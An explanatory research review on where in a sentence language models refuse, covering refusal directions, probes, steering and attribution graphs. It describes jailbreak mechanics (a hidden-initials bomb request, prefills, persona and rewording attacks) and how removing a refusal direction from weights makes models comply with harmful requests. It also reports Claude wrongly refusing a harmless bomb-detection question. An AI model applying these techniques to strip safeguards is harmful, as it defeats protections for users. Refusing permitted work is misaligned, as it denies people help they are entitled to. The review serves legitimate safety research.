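# Where in a sentence language models decide to refuse

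## How a chat model comes to refuse, and what "deciding" at a word could mean

Refusal means that a chatbot built on a large language model declines a request, usually because its developer has trained it to treat such requests as harmful. A refusal normally opens the reply, but sometimes the model finishes a harmful sentence first and declines only in the next one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one such reply by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggested that the model might have been ready to refuse and waiting for a new sentence. If models in general behave like this, the delay matters because a finished sentence may already contain what the user wanted. What "ready" and "waiting" could mean here depends on how a model produces text.

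### Tokens and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds. The model cannot delete what it has already written.

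Inside the model each token has its own hidden state, a vector of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the standard description. Writing xᵢ for the hidden state of the token at position i, each layer makes two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP step, a small neural network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

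The list inside the attention step stops at i, so a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The model therefore predicts each token from the hidden state one position earlier, as *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains. For example, the hidden state at a full stop produces the first word of the next sentence. If that word opens a refusal, the model computed the word's probability at the full stop.

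### The chat format

Even a model trained for conversation only continues a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library. A template turns the messages into one long sequence, with control tokens to mark who is speaking. In an example from Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the template follows the user's question about the capital of France with an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant" and a marker that closes the header. These fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply are the assistant header. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the header. Without it, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message. Mistral-7B-Instruct, by contrast, has only a marker that closes the user's message, which serves the same purpose as the header.

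The header's wording is the same for every request. Its hidden states are not, because the whole request lies before them.

Since the reply is only more sequence, a developer can write its beginning, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefills for ordinary purposes, such as forcing a reply into a fixed data format. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept them, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Researchers studying refusal can prefill the reply with a harmful sentence, cut off at any word, and see what the model writes next.

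### How training produces refusals

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then add safety training. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) says this typically involves supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each example reply to a harmful request into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request", and a reason. Lindsey and colleagues note that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to begin its refusals with "I apologize". Refusals in such examples start straight after the assistant header, so a model trained on them has few examples of starting one anywhere else.

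Pretraining and fine-tuning seem to contribute different things. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through 25 stages of its training. A simple classifier could read moral content from the hidden states with 100% accuracy at every stage. The internal pattern that separates refused from accepted requests in the finished model only weakly resembled the corresponding pattern in the base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one, and chance alone would give up to about 0.07. Lindsey and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate kinds of harm, and fine-tuning connects these into a general signal for "harmful request", which triggers a refusal.

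An ordinary chat model can begin refusing partway through a reply, because it computes fresh probabilities at every token. Safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens, a pattern known as shallow alignment, but a reply that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal forty tokens later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) are therefore too strict when they hold, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, that an ordinary chat model has to decide at the border between prompt and reply because its first tokens are already the answer. They contrast this with a reasoning model, which first writes out a chain of thought and can decide anywhere along it.

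### Probes and steering

Researchers study hidden states in two ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the hidden state at a given token and layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether a model uses information in its hidden states. The experimenter changes those states while the model is generating and observes the effect on the output. The usual method begins with a difference of means, which is the average hidden state over a set of harmful instructions minus the average over a set of harmless ones.

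r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction, r, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used hidden states at the chat-template tokens after the user's instruction and chose the position and layer that worked best. When they added r to the hidden states, models refused harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga. When they removed the component along r from every hidden state, models complied with harmful requests. They found both effects in 13 chat models.

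This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction. It doesn't show which token positions matter, because both interventions acted on all of them at once. Testing whether a full stop matters more than the word before it requires steering at single tokens.

### Why a signal at the full stop proves little

A probe for harmfulness could give a weak reading through the middle of a sentence and a strong one at its full stop even if the model doesn't check for harm specifically at the ends of sentences. A boundary (the end of a clause or sentence) is the first place where the whole clause is available. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes this argument for full stops in any model that reads in one direction, and it applies to any competent reader. For example, the invented instructions "Crush two of the tablets into your own tea" and "Crush two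 of the tablets into your sister's tea" differ only near the end, so no reader could tell them apart much before then.

Models also store information unrelated to safety at boundaries. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 and Pythia, which had no safety training, gathered the sentiment of a passage at commas, full stops and certain nouns and later read it from there. Erasing the sentiment direction everywhere removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews, and erasing it only at commas removed 36%. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, sometimes prepares the second line's rhyme word at the line break before it. In the example they tested, steering the model towards another word worked only at that line break. *Navigating the Concept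 Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues internal features that respond to sentence and clause boundaries whatever the text is about.

Models vary a good deal in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, gave three models short logic puzzles and set hidden states to zero, either at the full stops and question mark or everywhere else. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of twelve layers. The same was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's. Much of the GPT-2 result is due to the question mark that ends the puzzle; full stops were necessary in the early layers but never sufficient there. Words away from clause boundaries can also carry a lot of context. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well the preceding text can be reconstructed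 from a single hidden state, and determiners such as "the", which rarely end a clause, did as well as punctuation.

A rise in the harm signal at the full stop is therefore informative about refusal only with a comparison. Researchers can check whether the harm signal rises more there than the signals for sentiment or topic do in the same sentence. They can also use sentences in which the harm is clear early. In "The easiest way into your neighbour's email account is to", the harm is clear by "account", several tokens before any boundary.

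### Harm represented, refusal selected, refusal expressed

The word "decide" can refer to three events, which may happen at different tokens. The model represents harm when its hidden states distinguish harmful from harmless content. It selects refusal when its internal state favours declining over continuing. It expresses refusal when it writes the first token of the refusal, called the refusal onset.

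Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal inside models. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusal words without changing whether the model treats the instruction as harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found models that registered harmful content while writing it and kept writing. But they averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply, which can include several clause boundaries, so their result cannot show where in a sentence the signal occurs.

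Counting refusals does not distinguish the stages. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a low refusal rate may mean the model no longer recognizes the harm, or that it recognizes the harm but fails to act on it. According to the paper, these problems need opposite remedies: more or better safety data for the first, and a repair of the link between recognition and behaviour for the second. Selection is the hardest stage to isolate. Replying to a reader of their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the refusal direction may just call up refusal tokens, which is shallower than declining. If so, part of what researchers measure as selection is already preparation for expression.

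Observing expression requires a rule for where a refusal starts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses the start of the declining clause rather than the start of the sentence, so in "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" the refusal begins at "but". A remark that something is illegal does not count as a refusal on its own. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separately labels explanatory material that leads up to the refusal marker, and in such replies selection may come a whole sentence before onset. Searching for refusal phrases also introduces a bias. "I cannot help with that" is a complete clause, and complete clauses usually begin where another has ended, so a researcher will tend to find such phrases after clause boundaries almost regardless of what the model computed or when.

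### Refusal hazard

To compare tokens fairly one needs the chance of a refusal at each token among replies that have not refused yet. Let T be the position of the refusal onset. The refusal hazard at position t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

and the probability that a refusal has begun by position n is

1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

"The hazard at the full stop" is shorthand for the hazard at the position right after it, where the model chooses the token using the hidden state at the full stop.

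Suppose a harmful sentence has 20 mid-clause positions, each with a hazard of 0.002, followed by a full stop with a hazard of 0.6. The chance that the model refuses before the full stop is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. It refuses at the full stop in 60% of the remaining 96% of replies, or about 58% of the total. Altogether, the model refuses by then in about 62% of replies, nearly always after completing the sentence.

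If a second model has a hazard of 0.045 at all 21 positions, its overall refusal rate is also about 62%. But 60% of all its replies refuse before the full stop, so a user who wanted the end of the sentence usually doesn't get it.

Counting refusals by position misleads in a different way. With a constant hazard of 0.02, 2% of replies refuse at the first token and only 0.7% at the fiftieth, because by then most replies have already refused. The counts fall even though the hazard stays the same. The method of choosing tokens can also hide a hazard. Many experiments, including those of Arditi and colleagues, always take the most probable next token, so a mid-clause hazard of 0.3 can go undetected when a continuation has probability 0.5. Sampling many continuations from the same point reveals it.

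### Three rival accounts

On the boundary account, the model may represent harm in the middle of a clause, but it does not go from representing harm to selecting refusal until the clause is complete.

On the grammar account, the model selects refusal earlier, as soon as the harm is plain, but can't start the refusal until the sentence reaches a point where it fits grammatically. The model learned in pretraining that "I cannot" hardly ever follows "mix the". Until the clause ends, this outweighs the model's tendency to refuse.

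In the distance account, refusal depends on the number of tokens since the start of the reply, not on boundaries, because the refusals in safety training came at the start.

| Test | Boundary account | Grammar account | Distance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal mid-clause, once the harm is plain | Weak until the boundary | Already strong | Varies with token count; no jump at the boundary |
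| An earlier full stop, with token count and content held equal | Hazard rises there | Hazard rises there | No change |
| Mid-clause points where an interruption is grammatical, such as after a dash | Hazard stays low | Hazard rises | Same as neighbouring tokens |
| Erasing the refusal signal at mid-clause tokens only | Refusal at the boundary survives | Refusal at the boundary weakens | Same effect as erasing it at a boundary equally far into the reply |
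| A similar boundary much later in the reply | Similar hazard | Similar hazard | Different hazard, lower if refusal fades with distance |

Moving the full stop is the easiest test to run, but it cannot distinguish the boundary account from the grammar account, and that distinction matters most for training. If the model has already selected refusal mid-clause, training only needs to teach it that breaking off is allowed; otherwise, training has to make the selection happen earlier. The erasure test provides some evidence, but a refusal that survives erasure does not rule out an earlier selection, because at the full stop the model can recompute the refusal from the harmful words before it.

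The first token of a reply can't distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict a high hazard there. It is at distance zero, it directly follows the boundary that closes the user's message, and grammar permits any opening at that point. Only refusals that begin later can tell the accounts apart, and even then the answer may be a mixture, such as a jump in hazard at each boundary, with the jumps getting smaller as the reply goes on.

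## Circuit tracing: one model that refused only when its sentence ended

Lindsey and colleagues traced a reply in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to refuse well after the first token. The user's message hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make one, and told it to answer immediately. Claude wrote the decoded word and a full stop, then a sentence that began to explain, and then a sentence that opened with "However" and declined to go into detail. When the researchers asked openly how to make a bomb, Claude refused from the first word.

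A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. This one worked for a single sentence, and then the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it worked and why it stopped working when the sentence ended.

### Attribution graphs

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to one output token. Single neurons are poor units for this map because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP steps with 30 million artificial neurons, which they call features. Few features are active at any one token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas or the end of a sentence. The researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

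To explain an output token, the researchers calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the token's score. They then discard the weak contributions and group features with similar meanings by hand. In their introductory example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

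The graphs leave two parts of the computation unexplained. Where the imitation differs from the real model, the graph contains an error node, which makes up the difference but has no interpretation. The graph also treats as fixed the model's attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention weight between them was so high.

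The graph describes the imitation, so its chains are only hypotheses about the real model. The researchers test them by steering the real model, which they do by clamping features, or holding their activations at a chosen value.

### Why the reply did not open with a refusal

For the open request, the graph shows a fairly direct route to refusal. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. These combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activated features for dangerous weapon requests. Those features, together with features for human-assistant dialogue, activated a general cluster for harmful requests and refusals. This cluster promoted "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals.

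Nothing in the disguised request activated this route. Instead, several parallel pathways each took the first letter of one word and promoted outputs containing that letter. The model never combined the letters internally, so no feature for bombs became active until it had written the word. It misspelled the word about one time in ten.

In ordinary refusals, Lindsey and colleagues often found harmful-request features active on the line breaks between the user's message and the word "Assistant". In the disguised case, two such features, one on the line breaks and one on "Assistant", reached only about 2% of their level when the request was made openly, so the model had not yet represented the harm at that point.

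Once Claude had written the decoded word, it could use that word when producing later tokens. It still did not refuse, even though a full stop came next. On the decoded word, the two most likely harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the open request. The next few words came mainly from copying and simple grammar, and the graphs showed no strong pathway towards refusal.

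The researchers' explanation is that the model had not combined "How to make" in the user's message with "bomb" in its own reply. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb on the decoded word, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Features for bombs in general had much less effect. They did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength, though they raised its probability from almost nothing to 6% and sometimes made the model refuse earlier, before the next sentence. Because ten times the natural level is very strong, the test shows that the feature for making a bomb can lead to refusal, but not how easily it does so in normal use.

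### Between the comma and the next full stop

The second sentence of the reply began "To make a bomb," restating the request in the model's own words. On "bomb", the features for making a bomb reached roughly 80% of their level for the open request, so the model now represented the harm in the middle of a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues then examined what else the model might have written at each later point.

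| Point in the reply | Position | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| After the decoded word and its full stop | Boundary | The model continued; the harm signal on the decoded word was weak |
| After the comma that ended the opening clause | Boundary | "I" and a direct refusal, with a probability of about 5% |
| After the verb that began the instructions | Mid-clause | The first ingredient, with a probability of 56%; a refusal within the same sentence in about 30% of completions |
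| After the first word of the first ingredient | Mid-clause | More ingredients, with very high probability, until a full stop or a comma that ended the clause |
| After the full stop | Boundary | "However" and a refusal |

The 5% and 30% figures are not directly comparable. The 5% is the probability of a single word, while the 30% is a share of whole completions and includes refusals that begin at several different tokens.

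Even so, the 30% is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that the model refuses only at boundaries. In these completions, Claude wrote a vague phrase in place of the first ingredient and added a relative clause saying that it would not give instructions. The verb still needed an object, so "I cannot" would have been ungrammatical straight after it. The refusal instead fitted the sentence already under way, as the grammar account predicts.

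It seems more likely that the model had already selected refusal when it wrote the vague phrase, because such a phrase is a poor way to continue a set of instructions unless a refusal is coming. But the boundary account could still be right. The main clause was complete before the comma and the words "which I cannot", so the model may have written the vague phrase for some other reason and selected refusal only at the comma. Comparing how often the model is equally vague in harmless recipes would help settle this.

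These refusals appeared only in sampled completions, because the most probable next word was the ingredient. If nearly all the refusals came from completions that did not include the ingredient, about two thirds of those completions (30 of 44) were refusals.

The chance of refusal fell sharply after the model named the ingredient, although the harm was, if anything, clearer than before. Grammar alone does not explain this, because a relative clause or a dash would have been as grammatical after a named ingredient as after a vague phrase. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the constraint to self-consistency as well as English syntax. Once the model had begun a specific list, the most likely continuation was the rest of the list. The commas between the items made no visible difference, since the traced reply continued past them without refusing.

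The sequence also fits the distance account badly, because the probability of refusal rose, fell almost to nothing and rose again within two sentences.

However, the figures depend heavily on the prompt. Replacing one word of the coded phrase with another starting with the same letter made refusal highly probable after "To make a bomb," up from about 5%.

### The "new sentence" features

In the graph for "However", harmful-request features combined with "new sentence" features, such as those that respond to full stops. The harmful-request features received their input from bomb-making features, which were active on the model's own earlier words. This is the evidence for the suggestion that the model had been ready to refuse once a new sentence began.

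Another cluster of refusal features promoted "I", the opening of a direct refusal, over "However". The model thus had two competing ways to refuse at the full stop.

When Lindsey and colleagues clamped the new-sentence features to zero and froze the attention patterns at their original values, Claude mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly instead. When they let the attention patterns change in response to the clamping, Claude kept complying with the request.

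The difference lies in how attention weights arise. An attention layer consists of many units called heads, each with its own pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the score that a head gives to an earlier token j when it collects information for token i:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two hidden states and W is a matrix that the model learned in training. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Token i then receives information from each earlier token in proportion to that token's weight.

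Clamping the new-sentence features changes xᵢ, the hidden state at the full stop. This changes the attention scores too, so the full stop may draw on different words than before. Freezing attention prevents this by keeping the weights the same.

With attention frozen, the model still refused after the new-sentence features were clamped, so their direct effect was mainly on how the refusal was worded. When attention could change, the same clamping removed the refusal, so the refusal itself depended on how those features influenced attention. A natural guess is that they direct attention from the full stop back to the words about making a bomb, bringing the harm signal to where the model produces its next word. The graphs cannot confirm this because they take attention patterns as given, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the key mechanism is missing from them.

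The result counts against one simple form of the grammar account, in which the model has fully selected refusal by the middle of the sentence and the new-sentence features merely make sentence-opening words more likely. If that were true, clamping those features should have blocked the refusal whether or not attention was frozen. Two other possibilities would each produce the outcomes that the researchers observed. The model may first select refusal when it attends back to the full stop, or attention may carry forward a refusal selected earlier and let it take effect where a new sentence can start.

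They also told the model not to use punctuation, a test that needs no access to its internals. This made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and in their example the reply continued past the point where the original had started to refuse. The result supports a role for punctuation, but the extra instruction may have weakened refusal in other ways. Text without punctuation also still has clause endings, and the model continued past those.

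Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states the finding more strongly. It describes a "tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms" and states that the model managed to refuse only after completing a grammatical sentence. That is true of the reply the researchers traced, but not of the roughly 30% of completions that refused within the sentence.

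### The same pull inside a refusal

A month later, Chen and Lindsey described a related case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results. They spelled out the dangerous word letter by letter instead of hiding it in initials, and Claude refused at once. They then changed the request to a harmless one, how to detect a bomb. Claude still declined to give advice about "creating" explosives, although the request was only about detecting them.

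The graph for "creating" suggests where the mistake came from. The reply had opened with "I do not provide", so the natural continuation was something that Claude refuses to provide. Features for refusing combined with the concept of a bomb to produce a typical forbidden activity involving bombs, rather than the one in the request.

Chen and Lindsey tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting each to −10 times its normal activation. When they suppressed the features that promote the word "bomb", the features promoting "making" fell to 1% of their original level. The sentence continued with the identification of specific people, which Claude also refuses to help with. When they suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, the features promoting "making" vanished, and the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which matched the user's request but isn't something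 Claude normally refuses.

The tendency to finish a sentence as it began can therefore keep a model refusing, just as it can keep a model giving harmful instructions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise attributes most of the effect of a compliant opening in four open models to "generic autoregressive conditioning" rather than to something that specifically suppresses safety.

The follow-up also shows that Claude does not always change course when a sentence ends. After wrongly refusing the harmless question, it began a new sentence and recommended contacting local law enforcement instead of correcting itself and answering. An opening can evidently influence what follows even after its sentence ends, at least when the opening is a refusal.

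The researchers have not established why Claude refused in the first place. When they traced the harmful-request features back, they found mostly error nodes. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembled jailbreaks that Claude had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

### Features for where a sentence can end

If a model delays refusal until a sentence ends, it needs some internal signal of where sentences can end. Anthropic found candidates among the ten most frequently active features in the same 30-million-feature network. One is active where a sentence is unlikely to end, and another at possible ends of sentences and clauses. Two more respond to line breaks and commas. The first two seem to be partly separate signals, since the cosine similarity between their effects is −0.14, and exactly opposite effects would give −1.

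These features are active in all kinds of text, and the researchers did not test whether they affect refusal. They make the grammar account more plausible, since the model continually computes something like whether the sentence could stop at the current point.

Similar features exist in at least one small open model. An August 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who come from five organisations, describes work by Hanna and Mueller on Llama 3.2 1B. That model has features for the end of a clause and uses them to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where the clause may or may not be over. When Hanna and Mueller altered these features, the model continued the fragment differently.

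In a separate study, *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in 16 models depends partly on the syntax of the request. The models were more likely to give a harmful answer when the request was not phrased as a command. The researchers could also trigger or suppress refusal by steering purely syntactic features. The study concerns the user's phrasing, so it does not show that the end of a sentence in the reply has the same effect.

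### How much one traced reply can support

The detailed account rests on one reply and a few variations from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample of successes. They present the bomb case as proof that such a mechanism can exist, but leave open whether punctuation generally helps a jailbroken model correct itself.

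The feature labels are another weak point. In the follow-up, Anthropic reported that some features had seemed specific to making bombs only because the example texts were too narrow. One responded more strongly to a username containing "bomb" than to a request for instructions. People also chose the label "new sentence" after reading examples, and the features behind it may respond to something broader or narrower. An inaccurate label would undermine the explanation of the clamping results but not the results themselves.

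A graph also shows only active features, so it can explain why the model wrote the next ingredient but not why the refusal features were inactive, which is the main question in the middle of the clause.

### Later attempts to trace attention

The most useful next step would be to find out what the full stop attends to and why. Kamath and colleagues developed a method for such questions in July 2025. It breaks each hidden state into features and expresses an attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the token collecting information and one at the token supplying it. In a multiple-choice question, the older graphs showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B". The new method showed that the attention heads responded to features marking the correct answer. Steering those features on the various options changed the model's choice.

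Applying the method to the bomb reply could show whether the new-sentence features direct attention to words about making a bomb or to an existing refusal signal. This would help decide between the boundary and grammar accounts. But the published cases cover word repetition, antonyms, multiple choice and checking statements, not refusal.

Attention also takes a lot of work to trace because many heads contribute to the same effect. To change one simple case of word repetition, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because others compensated for the ones they changed. In a GPT-2 example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of an effect, but five were enough after extra training made attention sparser.

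Tools for open models have begun to trace what causes attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced public graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention and its causes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that traces these causes without an imitation network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and labelling of features and used the result to study a jailbreak for harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but their method still does not trace how attention weights arise.

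The closest later evidence on refusal comes from *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), which studies a jailbreak that gets a model to continue a text instead of declining. It identifies "safety heads" and "continuation heads" by switching off attention heads and measuring how the jailbreak's success rate changes. The results support the idea that much of the conflict between continuing and refusing takes place in the attention heads, but they do not show that the balance shifts at a full stop.

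None of these studies repeats the new-sentence interventions on a newer Claude model. However, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same delay in open-weight models, which often refuse only after completing a harmful sentence.

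## Probing and steering: which tokens carry the signals of harm and refusal

An attribution graph explains one output token at a time. Refusal directions and probes take much less computation, so researchers can apply them to thousands of requests, but the results depend on which tokens they measure. Most researchers have measured tokens at the end of the user's message or in the assistant header. Fewer have measured tokens inside the reply, where the question about sentence boundaries arises.

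### Computing and removing a refusal direction

The method comes from Arditi and colleagues. They began with one difference of means for each header token and each layer. For position i and layer l,

r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

where μ and ν are the averages for harmful and harmless instructions. Llama-3 8B has five header tokens and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates.

To choose among the candidates, they needed a quick measure of refusal. At the last header token, they added up the probabilities of the next tokens that usually open a model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If the sum is P, the score is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

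They then removed each candidate while the model processed 32 new harmful instructions, and added it while the model processed 32 harmless ones. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered the score most, as long as it met three conditions. Adding it had to make the model likely to refuse harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last layers might only raise or lower the probability of the word "I". For Llama-3 8B, removing the chosen direction brought the average score on harmful instructions to −9.7, a refusal probability of about 0.006%. Adding it brought the average score on harmless instructions to 7.7, a probability of more than 99.9%.

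To remove the direction, one first scales it to length 1, which gives r̂ = r / ‖r‖. Each hidden state x then becomes

x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂

The number r̂ᵀx, called the projection, measures how far x extends along r̂. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest of x unchanged. For example, if r̂ points along the first of two coordinates, the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Editing the model's weights makes the removal permanent. Every matrix W that writes into the hidden states becomes W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so the model can no longer write anything along r̂. To add the direction instead, x becomes x′ = x + r at every token, but only in the layer that r came from.

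*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies these formulas to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but contrasts refused requests with those not refused, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. The resulting direction should represent refusal itself more closely, since models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

In nine of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the best direction came from the last header token. In both Llama-3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's message. The procedure considered only directions from header tokens, not from words or punctuation within the request, and scored them using only the first token of the reply, so these results are not evidence that refusal forms where a message ends. *COSMIC* (2025), which describes another way of choosing among candidates, explains that they are restricted to header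 tokens because hidden states there contain less of the request's subject matter and more of the model's preparation for its first output token.

### From one direction to several

Later researchers have mostly kept the method but questioned whether refusal has a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found that many directions can each control refusal. These directions form cones, so mixing a few basic directions in any positive proportions gives another direction that also controls refusal.

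*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. The directions differ, though similar kinds of refusal have similar directions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes these results to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, along with other features that shape the style of each kind.

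If a researcher looks for refusal in the middle of a clause and the reading along one direction stays flat until the full stop, the model may have no refusal signal before then, or it may have one along a direction the researcher did not measure.

### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal after it

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues took the difference of means at different token positions. They obtained a refusal direction at the header tokens, as Arditi and colleagues had, but a different direction at the last token of the user's instruction, which they identified with harmfulness.

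Judging a request harmful and refusing it normally produce the same words, so the researchers had to separate the two to show that the two directions do different things. They asked the model whether an instruction was harmful and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". To call an instruction harmful, the model had to say "Certainly", which usually opens a compliant reply. In this test, the two directions had the separate effects described earlier. When a reader of their online summary asked what would happen without the two fixed answers, the researchers replied that the results would be mixed, and that a model steered towards refusal might ignore the question and decline, or still answer something like "No".

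In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28. They used this separation to compare three jailbreaks at layer 27. A prompt that gave the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewording the request did the reverse, and disguising it as computer code weakened both signals.

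When the persona and rewording attacks succeeded, both signals were strong again in the harmful replies, but the model kept writing. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal came too late to change the course the prompt had already set. This roughly matches the grammar account's prediction that refusal is selected but not expressed. However, the same result would appear if the signal were readable in the reply but had little effect on the next word.

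The harmfulness direction, a difference of means at the last token of the instruction, may partly reflect whether that token is a full stop or a noun. The last token is often a full stop or question mark, and collections of harmful and harmless instructions can differ in how their entries end. Of the ten sample instructions that Arditi and colleagues print, two of the five harmless ones end in a full stop, and none of the five harmful ones does.

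*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the last token explained the prompts' projections onto the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs, and stopped using that direction as a comparison. An uncorrected harm reading at a full stop is therefore hard to interpret. Some signal remained after a correction for the last token, and pairs of models trained on the same recipe still agreed about as well on harm (a correlation of 0.74) as on refusal (0.73 to 0.80).

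### Safety anchored in the chat template

Even if harm is readable at the end of the instruction, the model still has to use that information when it chooses its first word. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined where the last header token gets this information in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

They first measured attention and found that many heads gave more weight to the header and less to the instruction when a request was harmful than when it was harmless. One head in Llama-3 8B, for example, attended mainly to the noun "tea" in a harmless request and to the word "assistant" in a harmful one.

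Attention weights do not show what a model uses, so they also tried activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. While the model processed the harmful request, they replaced what the attention heads collected from either the instruction tokens or the header tokens with the corresponding information from the harmless request. They then estimated how likely the model was to comply, using a probe at the last header token. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy.

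Patching the header in a few heads moved the model much closer to compliance. Patching the instruction had much less effect, and in most models a large gap remained even after patching hundreds of heads. Leong and colleagues call this template-anchored safety alignment.

The result concerns the last step before the reply. When the researchers patched the instruction, they left the header tokens unchanged, and these already contained information from the harmful request. The model could therefore detect harm at the end of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues found, and pass that information on through the header. The patching shows that this route requires the header, but not that the model first detects harm there.

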